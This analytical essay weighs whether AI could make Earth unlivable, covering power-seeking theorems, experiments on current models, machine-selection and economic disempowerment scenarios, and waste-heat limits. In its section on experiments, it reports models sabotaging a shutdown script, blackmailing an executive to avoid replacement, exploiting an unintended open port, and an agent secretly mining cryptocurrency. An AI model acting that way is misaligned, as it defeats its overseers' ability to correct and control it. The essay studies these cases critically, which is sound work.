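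Defenders can answer that a superintelligent AI could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about the AI's desires. That is correct, but the time and materials used and the risk of failure are drawbacks under a great many goals, and greater ability would often reduce all of them. Harm to people is different, because greater ability wouldn't make an AI either care about it or ignore it.

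Nate Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument relies on some account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin doubts that existing accounts, whether based on probability or fit, can support the dangerous version of the thesis.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have looked for proofs that would hold whatever an AI's goal happened to be. Alexander Turner and colleagues, Critch among them, published the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an AI that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one, with later rewards counting for less. They define the power that a state s gives the AI as

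Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the AI could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the AI might have.

Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with several states to choose from. If any set of rewards is shuffled among all the states, the highest reward will land in the room more often than on shutdown, because the room has more states. In this sense, staying on is optimal for most reward functions. The theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that it extends to gathering resources at other agents' expense.

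Thorstad tests the theorem by adding Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the AI does best by going there under most shufflings, so the theorem seems to imply that adding it would be an easy way to make the AI safer. A defender could object that a sensible AI would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do, and the theorem also no longer supports the prediction that it will resist shutdown.

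Thorstad also objects that engineers don't produce AIs by swapping rewards between outcomes. Thorstad would assign a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the road and −100 to robbing her. Swapping those values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad nearly became one. Upbringing made the robber's values unlikely, and training might do the same for an AI.

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's goals are random. An imaginary AI, Sia, assigns a value to each way the world might turn out. These values are random and independent of one another, and each has the same average and is as likely to fall above it as below it. Sia then picks the act with the highest expected value. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to choose either of two courses of action.

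Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. None of these is a general bias towards resources, and they can be weak. In one example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent, compared with a third each if it had no bias. The bias towards later choices can even endanger Sia's survival. If the safe option leads to no further choices, but Russian roulette does for anyone who survives, Sia will often choose Russian roulette.

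Philosophers also dispute whether rational agents are biased towards keeping their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. An AI that gave up its goals would have less reason to stockpile energy to pursue them.

Gallow's argument about resources depends heavily on the assumption that how much Sia values one outcome is independent of how much it values another. Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome came about, so a tonne of steel from a mill with one furnace and a tonne from a mill with two count as different outcomes. Knowing that Sia loves the first doesn't help us predict whether it likes the second. An ordinary steelmaker would value both tonnes about equally, which is why it would want a second furnace. Gallow's proof therefore applies to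 a mind whose goals we know nothing about, and is less relevant to an AI that wants more of some product and doesn't mind how it gets it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, allows different plans to lead to the same outcome and finds more support for convergence. Tarsney assumes an agent that always maximises its expected satisfaction, faces a finite series of choices, and has a goal drawn at random, without favouring any particular outcome in advance. He defines the agent's power as the range of outcome probabilities it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first position extends the second in every direction, so that the agent could improve its prospects whatever its goal, it will choose the first with probability 1. It will also accept some sacrifice or risk to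 get there.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might extend an agent's range in this way, but admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Real choices usually make some outcomes possible and rule out others. An AI that boiled the oceans could no longer bring about any future with oceans in it, so it would not have gained power in Tarsney's strongest sense. The theorem supports the claim that AIs would want compute they could get without giving up other options much better than the claim that they would destroy human habitat to get it.

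Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of every such random agent. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an AI can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a 50 percent chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. An AI that is happy with two of the outcomes should choose the first position, because it is certain to succeed there and has only an 80 percent chance in the second. An AI that is happy with only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 60 percent chance instead of 50, so neither position is more powerful for both AIs.

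This limits what convergence can predict among many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an AI has a good chance of nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. Bostrom's exception for rival AIs supports this view. The theorems are most informative about a lone AI that can take over, and less so about several AIs that would need to combine against people.

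### How random are the goals of real AIs?

Tarsney offers no argument that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and Thorstad doubts that they will. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that training an AI to be helpful may give it some other drive that only coincided with helpfulness during training. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for finding energy-rich food and gave them a liking for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that supplies no energy.

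Thorstad replies that today's language models understand morality much better than the simple game-playing programs in many of researchers' examples of goals gone wrong. When asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to consider giving everyone tumours for research and explained why. Soares answers this kind of evidence in the Clearer Thinking interview. He points out that chatbots, when asked, will say that a person with symptoms of psychosis should get some sleep, but some have encouraged the person's delusions in long real conversations.

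The chatbot cases give us less reason to think that an AI that understands morality will behave morally. They don't show that a more capable AI would want unlimited energy, since flattering a troubled user takes no more energy than helping one. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier complains that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. The assumption that an AI with strange goals would have insatiable ones may well be one of these.

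### Do current models take more than they need?

Experiments can at least test whether models try to acquire resources or protect themselves without being asked. In a 2024 case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe and AI Frontiers retells, OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. One server was down because the programmers had made a mistake. The model found an open port, started the server and completed the challenge. It gave itself access that nobody had meant to provide, but used it for the task.

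In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3 was trying to finish the problems, as its instructions also required. When they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later tested more models and found that some resisted shutdown even when the instructions were clear, in up to 97 percent of runs for one combination of model and prompt. Because the rates vary so much with the wording, they are better evidence that the models were confused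 about priorities or too focused on the task than that they had a stable desire to survive, though an AI that resists shutdown to finish a task is still hard to switch off.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models by putting each in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, the model's instructions also gave it a goal that clashed with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, though the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their position. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it said it was in a test.

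Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) came closer to testing whether AI systems want energy. They placed language models in a simulated grid world where agents use up energy, gather more of it, and die when it runs out. The instructions didn't tell them to survive. When energy was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents at rates above 80 percent. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone, compliance fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. The models may have been imitating the living creatures described throughout their training text. "Energy" was also a score in a game, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same models would want real-world energy.

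By contrast, a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues found very few cases of AI agents scheming, even where it would have benefited the agent. The researchers built realistic office and programming tasks that gave agents chances to gain resources, protect themselves or guard their goals in secret. Adding prompts that urged the agent to pursue its goals forcefully could produce high rates of scheming, but the behaviour was fragile. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59 percent to 3 percent.

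These tests provide more evidence about whether models protect a task than about whether they want a changed Earth. To show the latter, researchers would need to see models keep acquiring growing amounts of energy or compute after finishing their work, despite knowing that it harmed people. The rarity of such behavior in current models is only moderately reassuring, because newer systems are much more capable and work for longer, and because a model has little reason to plan a power station it can't build.

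The closest case to real resource-seeking was unplanned. Around the start of 2026, a team training an AI agent called ROME on Alibaba's computers reported what they had found after security alerts. During training, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks required neither. The team didn't say how often this happened, and it's unclear from the incident whether the agent was seeking money or had stumbled on commands that training failed to discourage. In either case, it used compute that people had already built and were paying to power.

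## Could machine needs reshape the Earth without any AI intending it?

An industry of AI systems could ruin human habitat even if none of them sought more compute than its tasks required, just as coal-fired power stations warm the climate although that is not their purpose. Two accounts describe how this might happen, and neither assumes hostile goals. Ellen and Landry's thesis of substrate-needs convergence relies on natural selection among machine parts, while Critch's account of industrial dehumanization relies on companies trading and competing much as they do now.

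### Selection among machine parts

Ellen's argument in *The convergent dynamic we missed* concerns machinery that can maintain itself, which nobody has built yet. It goes roughly like this:

1. Every physical part wears out, so lasting machinery must make its own replacements, and must run the mines, chemical plants and factories that they come from.
2. The parts vary. Software changes as it learns, and no batch of hardware is quite like the last.
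3. Each part affects its surroundings in countless ways that nobody designed.
4. Some of these side effects help to keep the part running or lead to more parts like it, so parts with such effects become more common.
5. No control system can detect and correct all the side effects.
6. The environment therefore drifts towards conditions that suit machines. Those conditions are deadly to people, so people die out.

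Ellen presents this process as the hidden counterpart of instrumental convergence, one that involves no planning. For example, a cooling unit might leak a chemical that kills the algae that would otherwise clog its pipes. Units of this design would last longer than others, so an automated factory that picks designs by their service record would make more of them, and the chemical would build up in the river. This would poison the river without any AI having decided to do so, and perhaps without any AI noticing.

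Ellen thinks even very intelligent machinery could fall under the influence of its own parts, and compares this to toxoplasma, a parasite of rats and cats. An infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cats, a cat eats it, and the parasite breeds in the cat. The parasite is far simpler than the rat and has no plan. Unlike the parasite, Ellen thinks, a part that takes over some function of an AI need not harm the AI. Such parts could help one another to spread. Safeguards that protect people would then be the burden, because they slow the machinery's growth, and Ellen expects selection to remove them. Error correction might even make things worse by removing the variants whose dangerous effects it can detect and leaving the others to multiply, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

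Living things have changed the whole planet by accident before. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthesising bacteria began to build up in the air, and it was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. The oxygen was a waste product, so the episode is good evidence that a growing industry could ruin the air unintentionally. It is weaker evidence for step 4, in which parts spread because of the changes they make to their surroundings. The bacteria spread because photosynthesis fed them, not because of the oxygen they released.

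Step 4 also faces a problem that biologists know well. A change to the whole environment helps every machine in it, including those that did nothing to cause it. Suppose one make of solar panel gave off a dust that kept clouds from forming. Rival panels nearby would get just as much extra sunshine, so the dusty make would gain no advantage, and it would fall behind if producing the dust took energy or materials. The biologist Richard Dawkins raised this objection to Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis in 1982. The objection doesn't apply to the leaky cooling unit, because the unit that leaks gets most of the benefit of clean pipes. Selection of the kind Ellen describes should therefore act most strongly on local effects and most weakly on planet-wide ones, such as the amount of oxygen in the air. Local effects could still add up if there were millions of cooling units on thousands of rivers.

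### Landry's estimate of 500 years

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of self-sufficient learning machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. By comparison, some 3.7 billion years passed between the origin of life and the point at which people began to cause a mass extinction. Ellen gives four reasons why machinery would be so much faster:

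- It would start with working software and factories that it could adapt, whereas life had to start from scratch.
- Hardware is standardised, so code can spread without much matter having to move.
- Factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, while people take decades to reproduce.
- The Earth as it is now is much further from what machines need than from what living things need, so machines would change it more.

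Most of these are fair reasons to expect machinery to evolve faster than living things, but none of them leads to the figure of 500 years. If machinery renewed itself every month, 500 years would allow 6,000 generations, which laboratory bacteria get through in about two and a half years. In a long-running experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, *E. coli* took more than 30,000 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present, although other improvements came much sooner. A machine generation may also take far longer than a month. A chip cannot reproduce without a chip factory, which takes about three years to build today, and at that pace 500 years would allow fewer than 170 generations.

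A proper estimate would need figures for how much the parts vary, how strongly their side effects influence their numbers, and how far the environment would have to change before people died. Ellen gives none of these. The claimed gap between the present Earth and machine needs is also doubtful, since most hardware runs well in the conditions people live in. Landry's figure is therefore little more than a guess. The true time could be many times longer, which would give people or AIs much more time to notice the drift and respond.

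### Is control bound to fail?

Ellen holds that human extinction would necessarily follow. Mitchell Porter, who debated the argument with Ellen online, agrees that physical needs would put pressure on machines in the long run and finds the scenario plausible, but denies that it is logically necessary. Porter thinks only some minds in some worlds could manage the pressure.

Porter offers the cow in India as a counterexample. People there could get more meat by eating cattle, but the Hindu majority has long refused to. A machine civilisation might keep a similar norm against exploiting the living world, even if some of its members would gain by breaking it.

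Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short by evolutionary standards, and that some people in India do slaughter cows. People and cows also need nearly the same conditions and benefit each other, which would not be true of people and self-sufficient machinery. Machines that broke the norm could also use what they took to expand, whereas a person who eats beef stops growing at adult size. Ellen concludes that virtually every machine would have to obey the norm.

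The point about expansion is good, but it is really about enforcement, because a society that can find and stop rule-breakers while they are still small doesn't need perfect obedience. The point about time is harder to judge. The Hindu norm has already lasted eight times as many years as Landry's estimate, but only about 160 generations, whereas machinery that renews itself every month would go through thousands in Landry's estimated period. Another commenter suggested that the norm has an economic use, since a family with too little land to graze a cow can still own one because the cow can wander and feed on other people's land. If that is right, the norm partly serves material interests, and is weaker evidence that a norm can persist against them.

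Ellen's replies rest on a general claim that control must eventually fail because it can never cover more than a small portion of what selection acts on. A control system compares measurements with a target and corrects the difference, so it can act only on what it measures and models. Selection, however, works through every physical effect that a part has on its surroundings.

Ellen's conclusion doesn't follow, because keeping people alive does not require control over every effect. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C without tracking individual air molecules. A civilisation that wanted to protect people could measure oxygen, temperature and known poisons, and act when they changed. The danger would come from harms that nobody thought to measure. For example, manufacturers began selling CFCs, a family of refrigerants, around 1930, but chemists did not work out that they could destroy the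 ozone layer until 1974, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. For Ellen's conclusion to hold, some harms would have to stay hidden longer or act faster than this one did, which is possible, but Ellen has not shown that it must happen.

Porter would use these considerations to argue that building AI is unwise, without claiming that safety is impossible. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is fair, but a practical argument needs an estimate of how likely the harm is and how soon it would come, and the only one available is a guess of 500 years.

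### Perfect copies and fast planners

Selection needs variation, but software can copy itself almost perfectly. A commenter on Ellen's essay suggested that an AI could protect itself with checksums, which are short numbers calculated from a file and change if the file does. A randomly damaged copy would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing a 256-bit checksum. Copies of an AI could also inspect one another and switch off any that had changed.

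Ellen replied that correcting a few flipped bits is much simpler than correcting computer viruses, the false outputs of neural networks or unforeseen interactions among factories. This reply is sound but incomplete. A checksum can confirm that a copy matches the original, but not that the original was safe. An AI that learns has to change its own file, and hardware varies regardless of the software. But operators could freeze a model after testing it and let only a few closely watched copies learn, which would leave much less variation for selection to act on. Adaptation would also be slower, which a company or country with rivals might not accept.

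Others in these discussions compared the problem to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that multiply at the body's expense, so something similar might protect an AI civilisation. But when a person's defences fail, only that person dies. A single AI system that ran the whole planet would need almost perfect defences for as long as it lasted. Several separate systems could survive one another's failures, but they would probably compete, which would bring back some of the selection the defences were meant to prevent.

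The same commenter on Ellen's essay also objected that engineers change things much faster than evolution does. Ellen concedes the speed but says that selection is more thorough. People designed the camera far faster than the eye evolved, yet a camera does not heal or clean itself. If both are right, planners would make the large changes and selection would slowly work on whatever they neglected. For the first few centuries, the plans of AIs and their owners would probably matter more than selection. Planners could correct much of the drift if they cared about people. If they didn't, they could deliberately make the Earth unlivable long before drift had much effect.

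### Machines that sell to machines

Customers currently exert the strongest selection on AI hardware. Data centre operators replace one chip with another because it does more work for the money, and they give little weight to its effect on the river outside. As long as the buyers are people, or companies that ultimately sell to people, machinery spreads by being useful to them. Critch worries about what would happen if automated companies increasingly sold to each other.

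Critch divides industries into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people and not machines, and includes health care, farming, education, entertainment and care for the environment. In industrial dehumanization, the machine economy grows until it can sustain itself, while the human economy declines.

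Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, explains why the process might not correct itself. Once automated companies supply one another in a closed loop, they no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no economic reason to keep people well. Before that point, they sell the rest of the world cheap and impressive products, and the change is so gradual that people struggle to organise against it.

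The cheap products also protect the companies in court. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch points out that antitrust cases depend mainly on showing that consumers are worse off, which is hard while prices are falling. In one version of the story, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies and their banks, but some countries relax the rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose importance. By the time people want to shut the companies down, doing so would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

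In 2024 Critch estimated a 35 percent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities and die out as a result. Critch gave a further 50 percent chance that people would survive that period but gradually cede control of the Earth to AI, then die from pollution, exhausted resources, war or some mixture of these. The last deaths would probably come between 2040 and 2050. That leaves a 15 percent chance of survival. These estimates imply that if humanity got through the early danger, which Critch thought 65 percent likely, it would still have roughly a 77 percent chance of dying out from the gradual process.

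These are one researcher's judgements, without a published model behind them, and few people who study the subject are so pessimistic about the gradual process. The estimate relies on Critch's expectation that the minority who tolerate the end of humanity will grow more powerful as the machine economy does. One critic objected that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power, so the main obstacle would be getting them to agree that the danger was real and on what to do about it. Another asked how industries that serve people could keep their influence if people had lost all economic, political and military power. Critch replied that people must keep some of that power to survive at all, which is why Critch wants to strengthen industries such as health care before people lose it.

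### If nobody needs human work

*TASRA* deals mostly with companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument to governments and culture, and discusses why these serve human interests now. People influence them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply because their work is needed. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent goes to pay for labour. People can buy what they want mainly because they earn money. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their income unless someone replaced it.

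Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares a future state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. AI police would be harder to win over than human police, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they began.

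Norway is a partial counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries, probably in part because its democracy was well established before oil was found in 1969. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on ordinary taxpayers. But Norway's officials, soldiers and voters are all human, so its example can't show whether democracy would survive if the government didn't need people to work for it.

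The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If a state taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could buy food again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Giving the state power to keep AI from manipulating public opinion would also give it more power over what people read. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say, from a worse one in which they cannot get necessities. In the milder outcome, human habitat would stay intact for the time being, but someone else would control it.

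Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues against treating the two dangers as separate issues. People use their abilities to earn wages, invest, form alliances, persuade others and win political fights. AIs good enough to make people unemployable would probably be better than them at the rest too, so mass unemployment would be the most visible part of a general loss of human power. Grace allows that either could happen alone. AIs that cared about people in the right way could leave everyone jobless but comfortable, and an extremely capable AI could kill everyone while they still had jobs.

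People who lose their work may not lose their political power. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet in many democracies they are among the voters politicians fear most. A vote counts the same regardless of the voter's abilities. Grace could answer that AIs would be persuasive enough to decide how people voted. But Grace assumes AI agents with agendas of their own, even if those agents don't wish to harm anyone, so the argument is only partly about unintended harm.

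### When solar panels outbid wheat

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people lose political power before they lose farmland. Likeable humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many argue for their own rights because people have trained or asked them to. Some countries grant those rights, and AI systems begin to run for office. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their makers. They soon do most of the world's producing and consuming, and outnumber human voters. Solar panels start to displace crops only after this. The robots also have no reason of their own to pay for cleaning up pollution that harms only people.

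This scenario depends largely on robots having rights. They would need property to bid for land, and a vote to help change the law that protects farms. But companies can already own land, so a company could do the bidding instead.

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic study of automation, gives a reason to expect fierce bidding for things in fixed supply, such as land, minerals and sunlight. If machines could do all the work, labour would stop being the main limit on production, and these resources could take its place.

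To see how this could affect food, suppose a hectare of land grows 8 tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for $225 a tonne. The farmer takes in $1,800 and spends $1,300 before rent, which leaves at most $500 for the land. The same hectare covered in solar panels might produce 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. If electricity sells for $50 per MWh and costs $45 to produce before rent, the solar company can offer $5,000, ten times as much as the farmer.

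These figures are roughly realistic for good land today, yet solar panels have not driven out wheat, partly because they need so little land. At this yield, panels on about 2 percent of the world's cropland could produce as much electricity as the world now uses. Prices would also change as panels replaced wheat fields. Electricity would get cheaper, so solar companies would offer less rent, and wheat would get more expensive, so farmers could offer more.

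Now suppose AI companies earned so much from each MWh of electricity that they would pay $500 for it. The table shows how high the price of wheat would have to rise for the farmer to keep the land, and how that would affect someone who lived mostly on bread and ate 250 kilograms of grain a year.

| | Wheat only | Solar, at $50 per MWh | Solar, at $500 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rent offered per hectare | $500 | $5,000 | $455,000 |
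| Wheat price at which the farmer can match it | $225 a tonne | about $790 a tonne | about $57,000 a tonne |
| One person's grain for a year | about $56 | about $200 | about $14,000 |

At $200 a year, grain would be a serious hardship for the very poorest people, but most others could afford it. At $14,000, it would cost more than most people in the world now earn. This could happen without anyone disliking people, because the solar company would be taking the better offer.

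However, electricity could not stay at $500 for long, because companies can build solar farms in deserts, wind turbines at sea and nuclear reactors, all of which can produce power for far less. Farmland would come under this kind of pressure only if demand from machines exceeded what these sources could supply, or if AI companies were in such a hurry that they took whatever flat land was closest to the grid. Market prices would cause starvation only if demand from machines were enormous and a great many people were too poor to bid against it.

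Pollution lacks even this restraint. Farmers can bid for land, but nobody sells clean air, so a machine company could poison it at no cost unless a law made it pay. Today the people who own, manage and inspect factories breathe the air too, which gives them a reason to keep it clean.

### Owners, voters and customers

High rents would not hurt everyone, because landowners receive them. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, about a fifth of a hectare per person. Even at the average wheat yield, which is about half that in the example, a person could grow a year's grain on 0.07 hectares. If everyone owned an equal share of cropland, they could all eat however high rents rose, either by farming their share or by renting it out and buying food. The people in danger would be those who owned neither land nor shares in anything else that was becoming more valuable, and a large part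 of humanity is in that position today.

Christiano made a similar point about companies in reply to Critch's 2021 story. A fully automated company still has shareholders, and if its AI managers did what the shareholders wanted, the profits would go to people, who would buy food if it ran short. Christiano asked at what point such a company would stop serving its owners. Critch answered that boards of directors would gradually give up control. Each board would tell its automated chief executive to skip time-consuming meetings because rival companies had dropped them, even though every board would wish they could all stop. Both accept that looking after people would take few resources in the long run, but they disagree about the early years, when Critch thinks companies with no concern for people could quickly get ahead of those that had some.

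Property is only as safe as the government that protects it, so the defence depends on politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity for AI agents. It answers the objection that such entities would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute wealth to those who lose their jobs. This is true under current law, and it gives people a strong reason to be careful about granting votes to machines. The argument is less reassuring if elections continue but AI systems write the laws, advise the politicians and carry out the decisions, as *Gradual Disempowerment* expects.

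In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would put up with so much. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including feedback that makes the danger worse and leaving out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ, so a loss of human influence in one would not automatically spread to the rest.

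The history supports Jedlička's claim that people would resist, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would win. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects some people to side with the AI industry because their livelihoods depend on it. Still, resistance would not have to succeed at the first attempt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that handing decisions to AI becomes an existential danger only when people permanently lose the means to take them back. A country that let solar companies have too much farmland could reverse the policy after a food crisis, as long as its voters or leaders could still make the companies obey.

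Governments already interfere with land markets to protect food. China has set a minimum of about 120 million hectares of arable land. In 2024 Italy banned most new ground-mounted solar panels on farmland, even though the panels would often have earned landowners more than crops. But governments can also put industry first, as Taiwan did when it favoured chip factories over farms during the 2021 drought. Taiwan could import food, so the decision was sensible at the time. A government that depended even more on its chip industry might make the same choice with worse results.

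Another reply is that machine companies need human customers. If people had no money, the companies that sell to them would fail, and then so would those companies' suppliers. This is a good reason to expect automation to run into trouble long before anyone starved. It also gives business owners a good reason to support payments to the unemployed. But demand doesn't have to come from consumers. Companies can spend their profits on new factories, and governments can buy weapons. China has invested around 40 percent of its economic output for years. An automated economy could invest a much larger share, as long as its owners preferred growth to dividends or its AI systems owned themselves.

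### Different speeds, different remedies

| | Substrate-needs convergence | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody in particular; parts spread because of their side effects | Investors, managers, governments and AI systems, mostly for ordinary commercial or political reasons |
| How fast | Under 500 years, by Landry's guess | A few decades, in Critch's forecast |
| What could stop it | In Ellen's view, only a refusal to build self-maintaining machinery; in the view of critics, careful copying and monitoring might be enough | Land and pollution laws, widely shared ownership, votes, and agreements that ease competition |

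If these speeds are roughly right, market pressures would determine the outcome long before selection among parts could. People who had prevented industrial dehumanization would still control what industry built, and would be well placed to watch for slow changes in air and water. Ellen's argument therefore matters most for a future in which a well-meaning AI has taken over and runs all industry. Many people hope for such a future, but if Ellen is right, the AI's good intentions would not be enough to keep people alive.

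Industrial dehumanization would also be easier to see coming than selection among self-maintaining machines, which nobody can measure yet because no such machines exist. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking how much of a country's output goes to AI instead of workers or other capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much they spend without supervision. One could also track the area of farmland lost to machine infrastructure and the price of staple foods compared with the incomes of the poor.

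## How much would AI have to grow before it made the Earth unlivable?

The heat from today's data centres is far too small to change the planet's temperature. It would have to double 14 or 15 times to warm the Earth by about 2 °C, and another two or three times to make large regions too hot for people. The first 14 or 15 doublings would take about 70 years at the pace now projected, or about 15 years if the industry doubled every year. Solar-powered machines would run short of land before they reached the heat limit.

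### Data centres and the Sun

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), and it includes ordinary web and business computing as well as AI. It was about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity use that year, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

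The table compares these amounts with larger energy flows. A terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts, and the last column shows each flow averaged over the Earth's surface.

| | Average power | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 TW | 0.0001 |
| All data centres, projected for 2030 | 0.11 TW | 0.0002 |
| All human energy use | about 20 TW | 0.04 |
| Extra heat trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added | about 1,400 TW | 2.7 |
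| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | about 122,000 TW | 240 |

Greenhouse gases warm the planet almost 70 times as strongly as the heat from all human energy use does. Data centres account for only about a quarter of one percent of that energy. The figures for human energy use and greenhouse gases come from *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), a study of how growing energy use would affect Earth-like planets.

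One percent of absorbed sunlight is a useful marker because it comes to 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as greenhouse gases now add. It equals 1,220 TW, about 22,000 times what data centres used in 2025. Their power use would have to double between 14 and 15 times to reach that level, and the projection for 2030 implies one doubling every 4.8 years.

This counts only the electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity it delivers, so machines running on nuclear power would reach the marker one or two doublings sooner.

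### From watts to degrees

The Earth gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space, as the physicist Tom Murphy explains on the blog Do the Math. The power that a warm object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which is the temperature in kelvin (K), counted from absolute zero. The Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. If machines add heat equal to a fraction q of absorbed sunlight, the planet warms until it radiates that much more, so the new temperature is

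T = 288 × (1 + q)^(1/4)

When q is 0.01, T is about 288.7 K, a warming of 0.7 °C. The heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a small rise in temperature gets rid of a lot of heat.

However, the formula assumes that nothing else about the planet changes as it warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Central estimates of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide imply about 0.8 °C of eventual warming for each extra watt per square metre. On that basis, heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by about 2 °C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.5 °C. This would be in addition to warming from greenhouse gases.

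Balbi and Lingam checked the simple formula against an earlier climate simulation of heat from human energy use in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming for the continental United States and western Europe, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This suggests that the formula is roughly right but somewhat low. The comparison is weaker evidence about feedbacks over the whole planet, because some of the heat released in the two regions blows elsewhere.

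Balbi and Lingam take their thresholds for lethal heat from earlier research. A rapid rise of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. A rise of about 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. At a rise of about 42 °C, large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would split it and the hydrogen would escape, so the planet would gradually lose its oceans.

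| Warming | Heat needed without feedbacks, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from 2025 | Heat needed with feedbacks | Doublings from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 2.8% | 16 | 1% | 14 to 15 |
| 6 °C | 8.6% | 17 to 18 | 3% | 16 |
| 12 °C | 18% | 18 to 19 | 6% | 17 |
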